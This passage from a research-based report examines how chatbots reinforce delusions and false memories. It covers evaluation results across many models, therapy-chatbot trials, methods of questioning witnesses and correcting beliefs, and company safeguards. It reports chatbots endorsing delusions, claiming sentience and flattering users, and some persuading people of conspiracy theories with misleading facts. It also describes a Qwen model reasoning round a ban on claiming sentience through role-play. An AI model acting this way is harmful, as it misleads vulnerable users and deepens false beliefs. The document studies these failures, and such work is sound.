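Moore and colleagues combine four of the behaviours into a "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming or implying sentience, misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, and using metaphysical themes. These behaviours appeared in 86.2% of replies in the original logs. The rate was 50.3% for a rerun of GPT-4o, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Metaphysical themes accounted for most of GPT-5.4's rate, and the model endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of replies. The table covers all 16 models tested.

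| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 9.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0% | 13.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 32.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
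| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

Newer and larger models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than its predecessor. Having a model reason at length before replying made little difference. A model that rarely endorses delusions may still respond badly to a suicidal user. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed fewer delusions than any Claude model but was the least likely of all the models to discourage self-harm.

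OpenAI's models did best in a test judged by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the research. GPT-5.4's lead is probably too large for a biased judge to explain, but rerunning the test with another company's model as the judge, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, would settle whether bias explains it.

### Why the original logs score so high

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% doesn't show that chatbots became over five times safer, because Moore and colleagues chose passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. For each behaviour, they looked for passages where it was unusually common, then read them to make sure it was there.

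Choosing passages this way inflates the score of whichever chatbot wrote the original replies. If a chatbot endorses delusions in half of its replies, some passages of ten replies will contain eight or nine endorsements by chance. A researcher who kept only those passages would find a rate of 80% or 90%, but rerunning the same chatbot would give a rate closer to 50%. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet its rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% in the rerun.

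Some of the fall may have other causes. The logs may come from different versions of GPT-4o, and the ChatGPT app adds its own instructions and sometimes memories of past conversations. Moore and colleagues reran the models without these additions, so they think their test may understate how often some chatbots show these behaviours in real use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) note that researchers almost never test the apps people use, though Shen and colleagues did.

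Comparing GPT-4o's 50.3% with GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress, because both models wrote their replies after the passages were selected. These rates apply only to passages from the worst conversations of 18 people. An ordinary user asking for a recipe would see almost none of this behaviour from either model.

### When more history weakens the warnings

Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each passage. In the passages about suicide, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

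Although GPT-5.4 did not always discourage self-harm, it never encouraged it in the main test. The score covers every reply in a passage, and some of those replies may answer messages that were not about suicide. Only passages late in a long conversation have 350 earlier messages, so the longer test used fewer passages than the shorter one, and these may have been harder. All the passages for this behaviour came from only six people.

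A broader analysis strengthens the evidence for the effect. Each additional 100 messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered its rate of discouraging harm by about four. This held after the researchers accounted for how often the original chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier in the conversation.

GPT-5.4 became less safe with more history, while GPT-5.2 became safer in the test by Nicholls and colleagues. The histories may explain the difference. Lee's conversation was entirely about one worsening delusion, so every extra turn made his illness more obvious. A real person's last 350 messages may include jokes, work and dinner plans, which could make a warning sign easier to miss. If so, a company that tests its chatbot only on dramatic invented cases will overestimate how safe it is in long conversations.

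The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and no published study appears to have tested them on DelusionEval.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College began building in 2019 specifically to give psychotherapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the app for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

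Symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Users spent about six hours with the app and said they trusted it about as much as they would a human therapist.

The 51% is a change from the start of the trial to the end. Some of it would have happened without Therabot, because people tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad. Comparing users with people on the waiting list accounts for this, but not for the encouragement of finally getting treatment. The comparison also can't show whether a therapy chatbot works better than an ordinary one.

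Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Depression fell more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire group, but there was no significant difference between the chatbots, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. Each group had about 60 people, so the therapy chatbot could still have been somewhat better than ChatGPT.

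*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found that depression was 0.40 standard deviations lower in people who used a chatbot than in the comparison group. The average user ended up less depressed than about 66% of that group. In eight trials that measured anxiety, the chatbots made almost no difference to it.

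Not every trial has found a benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) appears to describe the same trial. The chatbot was offered to these mothers in general, many of whom may have had few symptoms to reduce, but the trial also lasted much longer than the Therabot trial. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found a modest effect on depression, but the trials were too weak to show that the AI was responsible.

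None of these results applies directly to downloadable therapy apps. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Therabot is still available only in approved research studies, while other apps marketed as AI therapists are already on sale or free to use.

### How average benefit and rare harm can both be true

A chatbot could help most people with depression and still make a few people delusional, and a trial the size of Therabot's would probably miss the harm. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious delusion in one out of every 1,000 users, or about 1,000 cases among a million users. The chance that none of 106 users would develop one is 0.999^106, or about 90%. Researchers would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even if a trial of 106 users found no delusions, the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%.

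One severe case would also barely change the average. If 999 people improve by five points on a depression scale and one gets worse by 20, the average improvement is still 4.98 points.

Trials may also leave out the people most likely to be harmed. The Therabot trial recruited people for depression, anxiety and eating problems, and had no group for psychosis or mania. Its researchers also reviewed the conversations, which the maker of an ordinary app may not do. The trial lasted four weeks, about as long as the Danish student took to build his story with ChatGPT. But he wrote to it intensively, while the average Therabot user spent only six hours on the app.

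The trials measured symptoms such as depression and anxiety, and none appears to have asked whether participants had acquired false beliefs or memories. The questionnaires could even record a harm as a benefit. Someone who becomes convinced that he has made a world-changing discovery may feel less hopeless and have more energy, and so score as less depressed. Many retractors likewise reported benefits from believing that the abuse had happened. Researchers could easily check for new false beliefs by asking participants before and after treatment what they think caused their problems and how sure they are, then checking the chat logs to see where any new explanation came from.

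## Which ways of questioning and correcting people protect against false beliefs

Police officers who interview children about sexual abuse often have no other witness, so they need to get details from the child without suggesting any. Psychologists have spent decades working out how to do this. They have also studied how to correct false memories and beliefs, which is harder when nobody knows what really happened.

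### Questions that leave the details to the witness

The best-studied method is the NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The US Department of Justice page *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, on CrimeSolutions, describes the steps. The interviewer first explains that the child can say "I don't know" or "I don't understand" and should correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child practises by talking about something unrelated. The interviewer then asks for everything that happened, from beginning to end, and follows up on details the child has already given ("You mentioned that he locked the door"). The interviewer asks direct questions only after running out of open ones, and leaves yes-or-no questions for last.

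Each rule removes a source of suggestion. A yes-or-no question usually has to contain a detail, which is why the National Institute of Justice prefers "Where were his clothes?" to "Were his clothes on the floor?" Permission to say "I don't know" keeps people from feeling they ought to have an answer. Interviewers also avoid commenting on answers, because feedback can change how sure a witness feels. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* reviews experiments, beginning with one by Wells and Bradfield in 1998, in which hints that witnesses had picked the right or wrong person distorted their later reports of how certain they had been. A full record of the questions lets others check who mentioned a detail first.

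Interviewers can still be warm. *Meta-analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children’s disclosures* reports that building rapport moderately increased how much children disclosed (by 0.55 standard deviations).

In a laboratory test, Brown, Lamb and colleagues (*The NICHD investigative interview protocol*, 2016) interviewed 128 children aged five to seven about an event staged four to six weeks earlier. Open prompts drew answers that were more detailed than those to focused prompts and no less accurate. A Norwegian review of seven studies, *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children* (2019), reached a similar but more tentative conclusion.

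Field results are harder to interpret because nobody knew which allegations were true. When 11 detectives in Salt Lake City adopted the protocol, the share of cases that led to charges rose from 40.7% to 52.0%. Few cases went to trial, but 16 of 17 ended in conviction, compared with 7 of 13 before. Prosecutors and courts may have found the new interviews more convincing, but these figures don't measure the interviews' accuracy.

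For adult witnesses, the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s. The witness mentally returns to the scene, reports everything however trivial, and may go through events in a different order. In 1999, Günter Köhnken and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that the method produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews and slightly more wrong ones. About 85% of details were correct, against 82% in ordinary interviews. Those witnesses had all seen the event they were asked about, but mentally returning to a scene is risky when the event may never have happened. *Unringing the bell* lists it among the techniques researchers have used to plant false memories.

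### One leading exchange, rewritten

One question in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues mentioned a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", though there was no car. A witness who thought only about the camera might accept the false detail about the car without noticing.

Under the NICHD rules, the chatbot would first explain that it had not seen the robbery, that "I don't know" is a good answer, and that the witness should correct its mistakes. It would then ask her to describe everything she saw. If she wrote that the robbers came in through the front door, it might reply, "You mentioned the front door. What happened just before that?" If she never said how they arrived, it could eventually ask, "How did they get to the store?" It wouldn't mention a car unless she did. If she said she hadn't noticed, it would accept that and wouldn't tell her what other witnesses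 had seen.

The rules are harder to apply to the woman who asked a chatbot why she felt low, because she wanted an answer rather than an interview. The chatbot could still ask what had changed in recent weeks, offer several ordinary explanations, and avoid suggesting that something had happened at her uncle's house.

Older chatbots were poor at open questioning. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), either ChatGPT or an untrained adult questioned 78 children about a video, with a researcher reading ChatGPT's questions aloud. Of ChatGPT's 435 classified questions, 274 (63%) were closed and only one was fully open. The untrained adults also asked mostly closed questions (58%), but they asked 27 open ones. ChatGPT drew fewer false details from each child, but it asked about half as many questions, and the rate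 of false details per question did not differ significantly. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT was competent at following the guidelines seems generous.

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 asked an average of 8.69 recommended questions in ten-minute interviews with simulated children, while human interviewers asked 18.75. Newer models may do better. But in the earlier experiment where GPT-4 followed a guide to interviewing witnesses, its users remembered a robbery no better than users of the ordinary version. Researchers have not yet shown that following interviewing rules makes chatbots less likely to create false memories.

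### Warnings after misinformation

A warning can help even after someone has absorbed a false detail. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies in which people saw an event, received wrong information about it, and then got a warning just before a memory test. The warnings reduced the misinformation effect to 43% of its original size.

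That figure compares odds ratios. Compared with people who were not misled, misled people had 4.84 times the odds of endorsing a false detail if they got no warning, and 2.10 times the odds if they got one. If 20% of people who were not misled would choose the false detail, misinformation would raise that to about 55% without a warning and about 34% with one.

Warnings worked best when researchers explained why they had given people wrong information, as in a debriefing. No significant misinformation effect remained after such an explanation, though only three studies tested this. Telling people that there were definitely errors made no clear difference compared with telling them that there might be some. Overall, warnings hardly affected memory for details that the researchers had not altered, although some experiments have found that warned people also reject true details.

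Warnings may protect memories of repeated events, such as childhood visits to an uncle, less well. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four similar surveillance missions, then gave them wrong information about the first. A general warning reduced errors when people had to recognise the right details, but not when they had to recall the mission on their own. People may already struggle to remember which detail belongs to which mission, and false details taken from one of the other missions were harder to resist than entirely new ones.

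A line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes probably protects users less than the warnings in the experiments did. It resembles the mildest of those warnings, but users see it every day, while the experimental warnings came right before people had to answer, when they had a reason to think about where each detail came from. Simulated users who knew about sycophancy also did better than unwarned ones, but some still spiralled into false beliefs.

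### Reversing a planted childhood memory

Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, tried to undo false memories without telling people which memories were false. With help from parents, they suggested to each of 52 people two real events and two invented ones, such as getting lost or being in a car accident. By the third interview, the rate of false memories was 27% under mild suggestion and 56% under heavy suggestion, which included guided imagery and praise for any details.

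The interviewers then reminded people that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and asked where each of theirs came from. Next, they reminded people that repeated attempts to remember can create false memories, and asked them to reconsider. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, roughly where they had been after the first interview. The reminders had less effect on memories of the real events, which matters because a method that also made people doubt true memories of abuse would do serious harm.

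In *Unringing the bell*, false beliefs persisted more often than false memories. After the reminders, about 60% of people under heavy suggestion still accepted the invented event, though far fewer seemed to remember it. A year later, when everyone had learned the truth, 5% still had a false memory, but about a quarter either remembered or accepted an invented event.

A later attempt to protect people through training failed. In *Trained but still tricked*, Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) asked people which childhood events they had experienced, then falsely told them a week later that they had reported an event they had denied. Before the training, 18.4% of participants believed or remembered the false event. Some then watched a video about memory errors and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard and imagined, while others learned about musical instruments. Afterwards,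 25.5% of the first group and 25.2% of the second believed or remembered the false event.

The difference may lie in who seemed to have made the suggestion. In the first experiment it came from parents, so people could ask themselves whether they remembered the event or only their parents' story. In the second, it seemed to come from their own earlier answers. Another possible explanation is that the training was short and online, without an interviewer. If the apparent source of the suggestion explains the difference, chatbot users could have the same difficulty. People sometimes mistake a chatbot's idea for their own, and a chatbot with a memory feature may tell a user that she mentioned something she never did. Reading the old conversation would probably help her more than a general lesson about memory.

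### Debriefing, and the beliefs that survived

Murphy and colleagues suggested to people that they had once got lost in a shopping centre, then told them that the researchers had invented the event, explained why, and described how memory can go wrong. *Unringing the bell* reports what participants then said about their memories and beliefs.

| When participants answered | Remembered getting lost | Believed it happened |
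|---|---|---|
| Before the debriefing | 13.8% | 52%, not counting those who remembered it |
| Immediately afterwards | 11% | 6.8% |
| Three days later | 6% | 8% |

The share of people who believed in the false event fell by about 85%. The true drop may be larger, since two of the eight remaining believers seemed to recall getting lost on some other occasion, which their relatives may have forgotten. Belief dropped immediately, but the feeling of remembering took days to fade. Most people who still felt they remembered the event no longer believed it had happened.

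After only two short interviews, one participant who kept the belief thought it felt real because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". Someone who has discussed a false memory with a chatbot for months might find the feeling much harder to shake.

Another advantage of a debriefing is that the people who made up the story admit it, which rarely happens outside the laboratory. Nobody can make that admission to the woman who suspects her uncle. Retractors had to rely on things like outside evidence or an article about how therapy creates such beliefs. Even a clear correction doesn't always work. In some experiments, people read an invented news story that said arson had caused a fire, and they kept blaming arson after a correction.

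### Talking with someone who has a delusion

Someone with a delusion may take a flat contradiction as proof that the other person is against them, and agreement can strengthen the delusion. Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, which patients usually receive alongside medication, tries to avoid both.

The therapist first asks how the belief began, what the person noticed and how sure they are. The two then treat the belief as one possible explanation, look for others, and agree on a way to test them. A therapist might ask a man who believes he can predict the stock market, as the Danish student did, to write down next week's prices and compare them with the real ones. They would agree beforehand on what a wrong prediction would mean, so he could not easily explain it away. The therapist can take his fear or excitement seriously without saying the belief is true.

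The average benefit is small. Sameer Jauhar and colleagues pooled trials in 2014 and found that the therapy reduced positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, by about 0.25 standard deviations. In trials where the assessors did not know who had received the therapy, the reduction was 0.08.

More specialised therapies may work better. In a 2021 trial, Daniel Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 130 people with lasting persecutory delusions to a therapy called Feeling Safe or to friendly conversation with a therapist. Feeling Safe helps people learn through experience that they are safe now, instead of arguing over whether they were in danger before. Conviction in the delusions fell about 11 points more on a 100-point scale with Feeling Safe than with friendly conversation, a large effect (0.86 standard deviations). For chatbots, this suggests that kind conversation alone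 is not the best help for someone with a delusion.

Some recent chatbots question delusions and suggest outside help in simulated conversations, but no published trial appears to have tested whether such replies weaken a real patient's delusion. The results of human therapy may not carry over to a chatbot that asks the same questions, because a therapist can also watch a patient's face, notice missed sleep and contact a psychiatrist.

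### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

The evidence that chatbots can correct beliefs about public events is much better. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and two colleagues had GPT-4 discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it and respond to the reasons they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not rebounded two months later.

Chatbots can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories within days of an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all held conspiratorial views of one of these events. Those who discussed their views with a chatbot came to believe them less than people who chatted about something else or read a fact sheet. One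 to two months later, some analyses also found less belief in other conspiracy theories, but other analyses did not.

Relevant facts seem to matter most. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger drops in belief to factual argument rather than to rapport, storytelling or empathy. This limits what the method can do for the woman and her uncle, since a chatbot has no facts about what happened in that house. The method should work better on a claim like Allan Brooks's formula, which he gave up after a second chatbot disputed it.

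### The same tools can raise false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
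|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

Most of the chatbots were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

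Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut how much it misled people by about two-thirds and barely affected its debunking. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which it ended up arguing against the theory. In others, it still raised people's belief in the theory by choosing true but misleading facts, much as the agreeable chatbot did in the simulations of a user who reasons perfectly.

Correcting people after the first experiment lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to slightly below where it had started. A second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims, and people learned that the first chatbot had misled them. In the second experiment, one participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction.

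But the correction came straight after the deception, and these people had started out unsure. Nobody knows whether a second chatbot would do as well against months of conversation with the first, and none of these experiments were designed to test people with delusions. Warnings, source reminders or a therapist's style of questioning could plausibly help against beliefs that a chatbot has created, but this is apparently untested. Repeating the robbery experiment would be a cheap way to start. A week after the chatbot had misled people, researchers could randomly give them a warning, the source reminders or nothing, then ask about belief and memory separately. A human should deliver the same corrections to another group, because people who have just learned that one chatbot misled them may not believe another.

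## What product changes, clinical practice and law can do

Nobody has shown how to undo a belief that a chatbot has strengthened for months, so most safeguards aim to stop such beliefs from forming. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from simulated users and companies' tests of their own products. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of them prevents delusions in real people.

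### Training chatbots to agree less

A developer can train a chatbot to question doubtful claims instead of endorsing them. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with an October 2025 update to GPT-5 by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test |
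|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | From 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | From 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | From 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI chose test conversations likely to produce bad replies. If it chose them because an earlier GPT-5 had failed on them, that model was bound to score badly. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good reply. But outside testing also suggests improvement, since GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o in DelusionEval.

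In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. The scores came from simulated conversations in which Claude models also played the user and graded the replies. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) report in *An update on our mental health work* that Google trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, but they give no figures.

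Less agreement can make a chatbot seem less friendly. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, because Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. Anthropic attributes the differences to training. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus.

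### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's most drastic step was to withdraw GPT-4o, the model behind most of the delusional conversations that researchers have studied. It replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days because of protests. In January 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and noted that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, so this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Developers kept their access, so other companies could go on building chatbots with GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2026).

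*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X about the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. People also resented having no choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how many users felt this way. In a larger set of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 30% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

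Before the second removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users objected partly to the newer model's colder personality. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested a similar complaint by running three OpenAI models through the same 14 emotional conversations. An automated tool scored GPT-4o at 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini at 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-recognition score fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

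These results suggest that a chatbot can become safer without becoming less empathetic. But an empathy score may not capture what people valued, such as a familiar sense of humour. Someone can also grieve for a companion even if its replacement is kinder. Lai cites similar grief in 2023, when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play.

### Detecting delusions, and the problem of false alarms

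A chatbot can also check for signs of a delusion before it replies. Aquilina and colleagues compared eight approaches in simulated 16-turn conversations, using four downloadable models that often confirmed delusions. They left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already rarely confirmed delusions.

| What the model did before replying | Confirmed delusions less often? | Odds of directing the user to help, compared with no extra step |
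|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Comparison | 1 |
| Assessed the user's distress | No | 1.88 |
| Assessed whether the user had a delusion | Not significantly | No clear change |
| Wrote itself advice on how to reply | No | No clear change |
| Assessed distress, then wrote advice | No | 1.71 |
| Assessed delusion, then wrote advice | Yes | 1.91 |
| Summarised the conversation | No, slightly more often | 0.61 |
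| Followed fixed safety instructions | Not significantly | 1.71 |

Checking for distress cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their usual level in conversations without a delusion, but it had almost no effect in delusional conversations (0.36 × 2.69 = 0.97). There, the models detected the distress, but their replies still treated the delusion as true. Summaries may have made things worse by repeating the delusion to the model just before it replied.

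Even the best approach did not raise referrals to the level seen in conversations without a delusion, and it relied on the models' ability to detect delusions. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages that contained only distress as delusional, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. The simulated users also reacted to each reply, so some of the differences may come from how the conversations developed.

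A much better detector would still raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 700 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

share of alarms that are correct = 665 / (665 + 9,993) ≈ 6%

About 15 healthy people would be flagged for every person with signs of illness. These false alarms matter little if the chatbot responds by asking how someone has been sleeping, but a great deal if the company suspends accounts or calls the police. Even gentle caution can be tiresome. In an example from *AI Psychosis* (2026), a simulated user imagines running a small café where everything works out. The chatbot, which adjusts its replies to a delusion score, keeps reminding the user that the café may not exist.

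A detector could instead check the chatbot's replies. In simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues, replacing the first clearly worrying reply with a safer one made the chatbot's replies less worrying for at least the next five turns, by an average of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. They suggest detecting such replies and rewriting them before the user sees them. This would also avoid labelling the user as ill.

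### Fresh starts and limits on memory

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier replies that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with. Mehta and colleagues found that this consistency sustained delusional content more than any other factor. Allan Brooks gave up his formula after asking about it in a chatbot that had never praised it. Long conversations may also encourage attachment. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, every extra 100 messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about six percentage points.

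A company could limit the length of conversations or, as ChatGPT now does, pass worrying ones to a safer model. But starting a new conversation also erases warning signs, and some of the more careful chatbots became safer as a delusional conversation got longer. Users can also get around a limit by pasting in old messages. The evidence for starting new conversations comes from chat logs, model tests and individual cases, and nobody has tested the approach in a trial with people.

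Limiting stored memory could stop a false belief from carrying over between conversations, but this benefit is inferred, because studies disagree about whether memory makes chatbots more sycophantic. A less drastic option is to record in memory notes where an idea came from. The note "The chatbot guessed that something happened at her uncle's house" would probably do less harm than "User has childhood trauma".

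OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that ChatGPT now uses to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 70% to 97%. The notes do not cover delusions. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and wrongly recording that someone is suicidal would be a serious error about very private information. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time.

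### Claims of love or sentience, and break reminders

Google has tried to stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors, claiming human attributes or using language that simulates intimacy. The evidence for such bans is a correlation in 19 people's chat logs, where conversations ran longer after expressions of romance or claims of sentience. Role-play also makes a ban hard to enforce. In one test by Moore and colleagues, a Qwen model produced reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but was alive within the story through the user's love. That distinction offers little protection to someone who no longer treats the story as fiction. A strict ban would also take away what many people want from a companion chatbot.

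OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions but has published no results, so for now the case for them rests on reasoning alone. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, so with a reminder every three hours he would have seen about four a day. They might have prompted him to sleep, but they would not have given him a reason to doubt his formula. Reminders late at night might be more useful, since lost sleep preceded several of the reported episodes.

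### Referral to other people

Claude.ai shows a banner offering helplines, available in over 170 countries, when a small detection model finds signs of suicidal thoughts. Gemini now has a one-touch link to a crisis line that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The research group Transluce also found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk (Axios, *Study*, 2026). These figures don't measure how many people contacted a helpline or whether it helped them.

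A suicide helpline is also poorly suited to someone who feels wonderful and believes he has overturned physics, and a friend might help more. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. Someone with bipolar disorder could choose a contact while well, before a manic episode makes them reject help. But notifying the contact shares private information, and the user's delusion could later come to include that person.

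### Age limits

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. According to Fortune (2025), it first limited minors to two hours a day, then reduced the limit in stages, and introduced age checks. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that the ban took effect on November 25. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, and OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a system that predicts whether a user is a minor.

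Age checks can involve collecting identity documents or analysing conversations, and they will misjudge some people's ages. They may protect teenagers, but no company has published evidence that they reduce harm. They do nothing for adults such as Brooks, who was 47, or the UCSF patient, who was 26.

### Disagreeing with an isolated user

Clinical guidance for psychosis recommends acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues found that in delusional conversations, 73% to 81% of the weaker models' replies that validated the user's feelings also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this, but GPT-5.5 was equally safe and less dismissive of users' emotions (0.38 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2).

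OpenAI's own example of a good reply shows how hard it is to respond to a delusion. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges his fear, then tells him plainly that no outside force can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or doctor. Clear reassurance might help someone in a panic, but therapists usually avoid contradicting a delusion so flatly. OpenAI measured whether clinicians approved of replies like this, not how patients react to them.

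A sudden refusal to talk may be worse than continuing the conversation, because if a chatbot is someone's only company at night, refusing could leave them alone or send them to a less careful chatbot. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The chatbot could instead stop building on the false belief but keep talking about sleep, fear and whom the person could call.

### What clinicians can ask

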